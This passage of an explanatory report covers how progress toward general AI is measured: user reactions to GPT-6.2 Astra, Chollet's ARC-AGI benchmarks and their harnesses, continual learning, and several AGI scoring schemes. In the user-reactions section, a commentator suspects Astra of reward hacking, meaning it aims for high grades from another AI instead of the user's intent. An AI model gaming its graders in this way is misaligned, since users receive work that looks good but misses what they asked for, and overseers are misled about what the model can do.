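The second body of evidence comes from people who use AI at work. In late November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in his newsletter, thezvi. He writes that the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It can solve extremely hard problems, but he says it has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought AI no longer had.

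Many users agreed. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own writing, design and programming, reported that nobody there loved Astra and that nobody who tried it switched back to it. One complaint was that it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. Other users give their instructions to a different model, which passes well-defined tasks to Astra and keeps it from straying from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company has more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

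Reactions to Astra were mixed. One user found its judgement worse than the leading Claude models' but its writing much clearer, whereas Every considered its writing a step backwards. According to SemiAnalysis, Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks in GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from tasks in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data, so it respects users' wishes in some ways. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by that measure.

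These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, with no comparison group. A human contractor who received the same hurried instructions might also misunderstand them. To measure the problem properly, researchers could give models and experienced contractors the same vague requests from real clients and let both ask a few questions. The clients would then judge the finished work without knowing who did it.

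Such a study should also check whether the model misunderstood the request or understood it and did something else. Mowshowitz suspects reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the scorer intended. He thinks Astra is very good at producing whatever another AI would grade highly. Researchers could ask Astra to describe what the client wants before it starts work. If the description were right but the work still didn't match it, the problem would be how the model tends to behave, which a theory-of-mind test would not detect. Claude Fable 5.2's failure to preregister its study for Ethan Mollick may have been an example of this.

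AI can score high on emotional-intelligence tests and still draw all these complaints, because a test question describes one situation and offers four or five possible answers, one of which is right. A request such as "make this presentation better" leaves out the audience, the deadline and the boss's dislike of pie charts. A colleague would already know some of this and ask about the rest.

### Does reading people require feeling?

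Some people argue that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place. If so, a system that has never been embarrassed would lack something important for predicting embarrassment. The results from Schlegel and her co-authors count against a strong version of this argument, because either the models gave good answers without feeling anything, or they do feel something and Weeds is wrong to deny that they do. The argument may be stronger for unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, where there is less written experience to draw on.

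Schlegel and her co-authors say that their tests do not address whether AI can feel with someone. People's impressions do not settle this either. The paper mentions an earlier study in which raters judged ChatGPT's answers to patients' medical questions to be more empathetic than doctors' answers. But the raters were judging text, and a model that has learned from millions of sympathetic messages can write one whether or not it feels anything. Searle's question therefore remains open. A system without feelings could still count as general AI under a definition such as Gubrud's.

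There is more reason to doubt how AI uses its knowledge of people than how much it knows. It is no longer plausible that language models know little about emotion or converse poorly. The evidence for two other weaknesses is less clear-cut but more current. Nobody can reliably infer a feeling from a face alone, so software that claims to do so is unreliable however advanced it is. Users' reports about Astra also suggest that even a leading model can misjudge an ordinary request that a considerate colleague would have understood or asked about.

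## Can AI learn things it was not trained on?

AI has recently become very good at working out unfamiliar puzzles, although many people who call today's systems weak AI think these systems only repeat what they picked up in training. AI still has trouble keeping what it learns.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that tests of AI should measure how well a system acquires skills, rather than the skills themselves. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill,

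intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how much the new task differs from anything the system has seen before. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts learning, and experience is what it encounters while learning.

Suppose Ana and Ben can both hold a simple conversation in Portuguese, Ana after four weeks of lessons and Ben after six. Their equal skill isn't enough to tell us who learns more efficiently. If Ana already spoke Spanish and Ben spoke only English, Ben may well be the more efficient learner, because he started with less relevant knowledge.

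A high score on a practised task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a developer can make a system very good at almost any task even if, like AlphaGo, it can do nothing else.

Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given result. No general method can find that length, so nobody can simply calculate a system's intelligence from his formula. Researchers can still apply its logic by testing people and machines on new tasks that need very little prior knowledge.

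Some readers think the definition leaves too much out. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word. For example, an elderly judge who now learns slowly may still reason superbly about the law. But the definition suits the question of whether AI can go beyond its training.

### Grid puzzles

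Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, runs it. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

In this invented example, G is a green cell, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

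```
Example 1
. G G G .        . G G G .
. G . G .   →    . G Y G .
. G G G .        . G G G .
```

Example 2
G . G . .        G . G . .
G . G . .   →    G . G . .
G G G . .        G G G . .

Test
G G G G . G . G
G . . G . G . G   →   ?
G G G G . G G G
```

Several rules fit the first example, such as "colour a black cell yellow if it has green on its left and right". The second example rules this out, because the cells inside the open shape have green on both sides but stay black. A better rule is "fill any space that green completely encloses". In the test grid, only the two black cells inside the left-hand shape should turn yellow.

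Solving this requires only basic ideas such as inside and outside, not algebra or history. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person takes about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version. Puzzles in the second version, released in March 2025, take about 300 seconds because they combine several rules. A harder version of the example might put a coloured square in the corner to show the fill colour.

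Until 2024, most approaches scored below 20% on the first version of the ARC benchmark, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores rose with models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Practice may explain some of that success. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the successful attempts. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. It noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" while solving a puzzle. The prompt had given the model only numbers and had not mentioned ARC-AGI, whose files use 3 for green. By Chollet's definition, scores that depend on such practice are weaker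 evidence of intelligence.

### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

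One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover which shape she controls, what happens when she meets a guard and where to go. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public ones should help less.

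#### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player needs. Moves and clicks count, but thinking does not. If the typical human player completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores only 1%. Being more than 1.15 times as efficient as the human baseline earns no further credit. Later levels have more weight, as in this invented game with five levels:

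| Level | Person's actions | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 30 | Not completed | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The AI scores 15% for the game, even though it completed three of the five levels. The final result is the average over all games. An AI with a low score may therefore have completed a fair number of levels.

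#### How well people do

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat, and had one attempt at each game. The baseline *h* is the median number of actions for people who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number, but changed this because one lucky choice could affect the baseline too much. The revisions to the scoring rule raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

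ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people beat each game, not that most people can beat them all. In the published records, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (about 42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game beat it, while only two of 14 beat another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

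### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games used to test leading models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

The earliest scores may have made AI look worse at learning than it was. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the coloured grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of the text versions, although its preview version had scored only 0.4% on the private games. The two results are not directly comparable, because the private games are harder and the text versions were not exact copies, as some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Still, the result suggests that part of the difficulty was in seeing the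 grid rather than working out the rules.

#### Why the harness mattered

A language model's only input is the text and images in its current request. In ARC-AGI-3, each action needs a new request, so the harness determines what information from earlier turns the model receives.

A model such as Astra writes out private reasoning before it acts, then gives a short reply. The standard harness keeps the replies, where the model can leave notes for itself, but discards the private reasoning. A model may spend several minutes working out that blue blocks push red ones, but unless it writes this in its notes, it will have to work it out again on the next turn.

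OpenAI noticed the problem in July when it examined the games of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold little more than 40 screens. OpenAI kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced old messages with summaries, a technique it calls compaction. With both changes, the model raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

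ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls a harness with these two features the Provider Adapter. With it, Astra scored 99.9% at the "high" reasoning setting, and 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this beat Astra's best score in the standard harness by 34 points. Remembering earlier work therefore helped Astra more than reasoning more about each move.

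One odd result fits this explanation. In the standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%). This may be because a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its replies, which the harness keeps.

#### Which score should count?

A harness can help a model too much, so that much of the intelligence in the result belongs to the people who designed the harness. In one early test, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game stayed at 0%.

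The Provider Adapter is different because its settings have nothing to do with puzzle games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a company's API customers. He admits that comparisons between companies become less fair when each uses its own settings.

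The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing Astra with other models in the same standard harness. But the 99.9% score seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move, and OpenAI's products don't make its models discard theirs either.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. In one game, Astra seems to have formed a useful model of the game's small world. It invented a shorthand for the moving parts and used it to plan moves such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2".

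Action counts don't include the money spent. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the standard for efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, but the games cover only a small part of what people can learn. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, each level has a definite end, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A new restaurant manager, by contrast, has to deal with customers and staff who react unpredictably, act while things are happening, and decide for herself what counts as success.

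The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra still failed often. It says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. New tests fit its stated aim, which has always been to find whatever gap remains between people and machines, though critics could accuse it of changing the standard.

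Chollet's definition is also hard to apply because outsiders don't know how much practice Astra had at similar games. The private games are new, but so were the private puzzles in the first two versions, and the foundation believes practice helped models solve those. If Astra had trained on thousands of puzzle games with hidden rules, its score would be less impressive. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, recommends new games that contradict players' usual assumptions and make them recover from mistakes.

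Even with this doubt, AI can do more than repeat its training. Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen before and used what it learned on harder levels.

### Learning that lasts

Playing a game does not change Astra's network. A person who played tu93 on Monday would probably do better on Tuesday, but Astra would start over unless someone had saved its notes. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this kind of retention, because it measures how well players do on their first attempt.

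AI systems can gain knowledge after training in three main ways:

- **Learning within a session.** The model uses information in its current conversation. If a user explains that "the Tuesday report" means the sales figures, the model can use the phrase correctly from then on. The knowledge disappears when the session ends.
- **External notes and retrieval.** Software saves useful text and puts it into a later session. To choose what to include, it may turn each note and the current question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and then pick the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's.
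- **Changing the network.** Further training adjusts the network's internal values, so the new knowledge or skill is available without notes.

Notes work well for many facts, but the software has to find the right note. If someone asks who can sign a contract on Friday, a search for notes about contracts could easily miss the crucial one, which records only that Dana is away all week.

#### Why new training can erase old knowledge

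Changing the network is difficult because the same values support many different skills. Imagine a tiny network with two values, *w* and *v*, that responds to the inputs *x* and *y* with

output = *wx* + *vy*

The network has learned that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, using *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. Its developers now train it on one new fact, that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, only *w* affects the answer, so training raises *w* to 3. The network now gets the new fact right, but it gives 3 + 1 = 4 for the old inputs instead of 2.

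The network could have got both examples right, since *w* = 3 and *v* = −1 gives the correct answer for each. Training on the new example didn't find these values because it didn't penalize errors on the old one. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, training a large language model on one company's accounts could make it worse at programming or less polite.

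Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones. In the tiny network, this would give *w* = 3 and *v* = −1. With a large model, they have to choose which old examples to include from an enormous number, then test whether the model has become worse at anything else. They can also protect the values that matter most to existing skills, but this leaves the model less freedom to learn new skills.

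A model that learned from every user would cause further problems. It could learn a user's mistakes or reveal one user's secrets to another. Malicious users could teach it bad habits. Its developers would also find it hard to vouch for its safety, because it would keep changing after they tested it.

#### Learning on the job

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model can benefit from better record-keeping within a long task, but it doesn't show that the model retained anything afterwards.

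Robots provide a clearer example of lasting change, because extra training taught Google DeepMind's robots their job at Mercedes-Benz. But engineers have to prepare and run this training, whereas an employee learns new tasks as she works.

### Could notes be enough?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believes AGI is close but thinks important abilities are still missing. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises the problems he described in an April 2026 interview:

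- continual learning, because models don't automatically update their knowledge after new experiences
- memory, because they can lose track of important details in long conversations and tasks
- reasoning, because they can solve difficult problems and still make basic logical mistakes
- consistency, because their performance is unreliable

AI has advanced since April, especially in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the case that models reason poorly in general. But a model that proves theorems can still make silly mistakes elsewhere, and the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that consistency is still a problem. Continual learning differs most from the other items on the list, because even a more intelligent network would forget each session unless something outside it kept a record.

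One reply is that AI may not need to learn as people do. Doctors keep patient files because they can't remember everyone's test results, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. A model can read such a file much faster than a doctor. If it can process a very long text at once, users could give it a year's worth of notes at the start of each session.

Notes can even store some skills. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. For tu93, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths through the maze, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. If someone saved these programs, Astra could use them the next day without any change to its network.

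Relying on notes suits tasks with rules that someone can write down. An experienced teacher can tell when a class is about to lose interest, but she may not be able to explain how she knows. Even if she left her replacement a notebook full of advice, he would still need practice. A model that relies on notes would be in a similar position every morning, no better at reading a classroom even if its notes had improved.

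Notes and long contexts may therefore be enough for work that relies mostly on facts and procedures, such as processing insurance claims. They are less likely to be enough for jobs in which people improve through years of practice. A system with excellent notes could meet a definition such as OpenAI's, which is based only on the work a system does. Chollet's standard is stricter, because people acquire some skills that they cannot write down.

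## How can progress toward general intelligence be scored?

Today's best models can prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, but they keep almost nothing from one session to the next unless software saves notes for them. Anyone measuring progress toward general AI has to decide how much such a gap should count. Researchers have tried scoring progress with levels, percentages and profiles, and the same model can look halfway to general AI by one method and close to the starting point by another.

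### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid for scoring AI systems. Its rows measure performance, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. General systems can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On each task, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation program would be compared with people who speak both languages.

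| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL·E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
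| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

Morris and her co-authors counted chatbots as general AI three years ago, though at the lowest level. They rated the chatbots competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right.

Mathematics no longer holds the best models back, but that doesn't settle whether they have reached a higher level of general intelligence. "Levels of AGI" defines a "competent" AGI as one that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, but it does not list the tasks. An enthusiast who counts programming, proofs and essays can therefore reach a different answer from a sceptic who counts remembering a client's preferences and noticing a customer's mood.

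### Ten domains and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks in October 2025, grouped into ten domains worth 10 points each. They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 each for deduction and theory of mind, and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which they treat as AGI.

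| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Keeping sounds, images and video in mind |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly invented answers |
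| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, using a mouse |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the name of someone the user mentioned yesterday. Retrieval means finding information the system already has, quickly and without making things up.

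GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, describes some of the gaps in more detail. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, scored 43.8% and people scored 88.9%. GPT-5 also invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual knowledge. Khoja, who also worked on the ten-domain score, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

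#### No official score for newer models

The ten-domain score is of little help in judging today's best systems, because in August 2026 the official page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, also relied on the 2025 scores.

GPT-6 Astra would very likely score higher than GPT-5 for on-the-spot reasoning, given its results on ARC-AGI-3. But no one can work out its full profile from published benchmarks. The AGI Society noted in September that nobody had directly tested Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also noted that, according to OpenAI, a different model produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A total that combined the best published result in each domain from different models would not be the score of any single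 system.

Outsiders could score Astra themselves. The definition is a set of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed exam, so evaluators can write new questions and switch to better tests as they appear. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the exact questions, but two careful evaluators might give the same model different totals.

#### What the points reward

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, one advantage of this scheme is that psychologists established its structure before anyone tested these models, so a company cannot quietly drop a domain in which its model does badly. But the paper also notes that adapting human tests to machines and choosing the weights were later decisions, specific to AI.

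Some of the weights are odd. Speed counts as much as all of on-the-spot reasoning. One of the ten parts of speed, pointer fluency, is worth 1 point, as much as planning and half as much as theory of mind. An evaluator might test pointer fluency by asking the system to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights for the domains as a way to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

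The 100% mark is higher than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area they test. A lawyer with no sense of rhythm, for example, would score below 100%. GPT-5, at 57%, is therefore less than 43 percentage points behind a typical graduate.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Adding up domain scores lets a strong result in one domain offset a weak result in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that this overstates progress, because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. For example, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable storage, so one very weak ability can limit the rest.

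Fourati proposes a family of averages called power means. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *xₙ*,

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores have more influence. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its values approach the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

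Suppose one system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, while another scores 75 in all ten. The first system has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 = 82 and a harmonic mean of 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) = 50. Both means are 75 for the second system, so it ranks lower by arithmetic mean but higher by harmonic mean.

| Average | *p* | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 82 | 75 |
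| Geometric mean | 0 | About 72 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 50 | 75 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10 | 75 |

The same scores can produce different rankings depending on the rule used to combine them. The arithmetic mean ranks the uneven system first, and all the other rules rank it second.

The right rule depends on what the system will be used for. If each task needed only one ability, chosen at random, and the scores were chances of success, the uneven system would succeed 82% of the time. If each task needed all ten abilities, and a failure in any one ruined the result, it would succeed only 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%, of the time. Most real work is somewhere in between. An accountant, for example, needs to remember what a client told her last week but rarely needs a sense of rhythm.

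#### What happens to GPT-5

To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages M_p over every value of *p* from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. In Fourati's paper, GPT-5 scores 58% by the arithmetic mean, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Its score falls to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and almost zero at the negative exponents shown.

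The single zero for memory storage causes most of this fall, and the result depends on what number replaces it. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. The original test awards points too coarsely to show which replacement is closer to the truth, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models as scoring "near 0%" for storage.

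Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's score for storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but by Fourati's formula the coherence score would rise from 24% to roughly 55%. A model that gained a limited ability to remember things from one day to the next would therefore appear to have covered almost a third of the distance to AGI. The coherence score is useful for exposing a missing ability because it is so sensitive, but this also makes it a poor measure of overall progress.

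Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% was much closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's grid puzzles, where two settings of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because test designers can make scores as low as they like by choosing harder questions. The match has also probably not lasted, because Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while developers still haven't solved continual learning.

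An arithmetic mean, by contrast, can hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. But the strictest averages can penalize such a weakness too heavily. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories may still hold a conversation, do arithmetic and play cards well, yet a harmonic mean could put her score close to zero. Hardly anyone would call that a fair measure of her intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total, so that readers can see the zero for memory storage.

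#### When a workaround counts as an ability

Outside help can hide an AI system's weaknesses. A long context can substitute for lasting memory, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can make a system seem more general than it is.

Some test tasks do not separate a workaround from the real ability. One sample question asks the system to recall the user's grocery list. A product that saves notes could answer it without any change to the network. A model that scores zero for storage without notes might score well above zero if the evaluator gives full credit for using them. Google DeepMind's method leans toward giving credit, because it tests the whole system, including its built-in tools.

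### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the averaging problem by scoring the ten faculties separately. They argue that earlier attempts to measure AGI, including the ten-domain score, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Evaluators test each faculty with a wide range of tasks and plot the percentage of adults in the human baseline that the system beats. The tasks should be held out, meaning developers have not seen them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since a test of only hard questions could miss a failure that any adult would notice. The format should vary too, because a model may be good at multiple choice without being good at reasoning.

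The profile should also show how uncertain each score is. A model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts, and a task meant to measure attention may instead measure eyesight. Without an estimate of this uncertainty, a reader can't tell whether a model at the 55th percentile is really better than one at the 48th.

The choice of faculties affects which strengths and weaknesses stand out. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, so a weakness there would be as prominent as one in reasoning. The ten-domain score spreads social abilities across knowledge, vision and reasoning, and gives theory of mind only 2 points out of 100. Mathematics and reading have their own domains in that score but are not separate faculties in DeepMind's list, which instead includes attention, metacognition and executive functions.

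#### Where is the pass mark?

Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that DeepMind's researchers would require an AGI to match the median person on all ten faculties. The researchers themselves describe such a system more cautiously, as one they expect to do well in many real-world situations. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on every faculty, they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

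Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than being an average person. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above it on all ten. But people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so the share would be larger, though still well below half. This standard therefore requires a machine to have fewer weak spots than most people. That is reasonable for a system meant to replace people in many different jobs, but calling the standard average human intelligence would be misleading.

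#### Results so far

The three profiles in DeepMind's paper describe imaginary systems, and nobody appears to have since published a complete profile of a real one. The main obstacle is a lack of tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public.

To fill these gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for the five neglected faculties. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an entrant called zxsimon writes that his team won the prize for executive functions. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers the same five faculties with 452 questions and includes an additional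 task developed during the contest.

These are parts of a profile. Completing it would require private versions of the tests and a large, representative sample of people willing to spend many hours taking them.

### Measuring speed without a finish line

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures how fast models are improving. A single test can't show this for long, because models soon score close to 100% on it, and older models may have scored zero. Models also take different sets of tests, so their average scores are not comparable.

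Epoch estimates one ability value for each model and one difficulty value for each benchmark, so that together they fit all the known scores as well as possible. The basic formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. In an invented example with *a* = 0.1 and *D* = 140, a model with an ability of 150 would score about 73% and one with 160 about 88%. Two models that have never taken the same test are still comparable if other models link their tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

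*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, lists scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5 on this scale. It estimates that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, so progress from GPT-5 to Astra continued at about that rate.

None of these numbers means "human level". Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so 150 is an arbitrary reference point. Epoch could give the same benchmarks to people, but a single human score would be hard to interpret. A typical adult would beat many models on some visual puzzles and do much worse than them on graduate physics, so their score would depend on which tests they took.

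A single ability value also hides differences between models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, scores each model overall and in seven categories. Models with similar overall scores had noticeably different category scores. The Epoch index can therefore show that models have improved rapidly without showing whether they have improved in their weakest area.

### Do human categories fit machines?

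Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. People who are good at remembering lists of digits are usually good at remembering lists of words too, so psychologists infer a shared ability behind both. Scores on almost all mental tests are also correlated to some extent, which is the basis for the idea of general intelligence. Psychologists can therefore learn a good deal about a person from a short test.

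Inferring other abilities from a vocabulary test may not work for a machine. A person who can define thousands of rare words has usually read and understood a great deal, and psychologists have data showing what else such a person is likely to be good at. A language model can define the words because they appear in its training text, so its vocabulary may be weak evidence of how well it can mentally rotate a shape.

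Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that various AI abilities rise together with the amount of computation used in pretraining. This resembles the correlation among human abilities, but larger and newer models may be better at everything simply because their developers spent more on every kind of training, not because one underlying ability improves the rest. Similarly, taller schoolchildren read better on average because they are older.

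#### When a reasoning test measures eyesight

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. It measures reasoning in people because almost everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as written descriptions instead of pictures, and with the descriptions they beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging the grids in ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic made models do much worse, though most people would hardly notice the difference.

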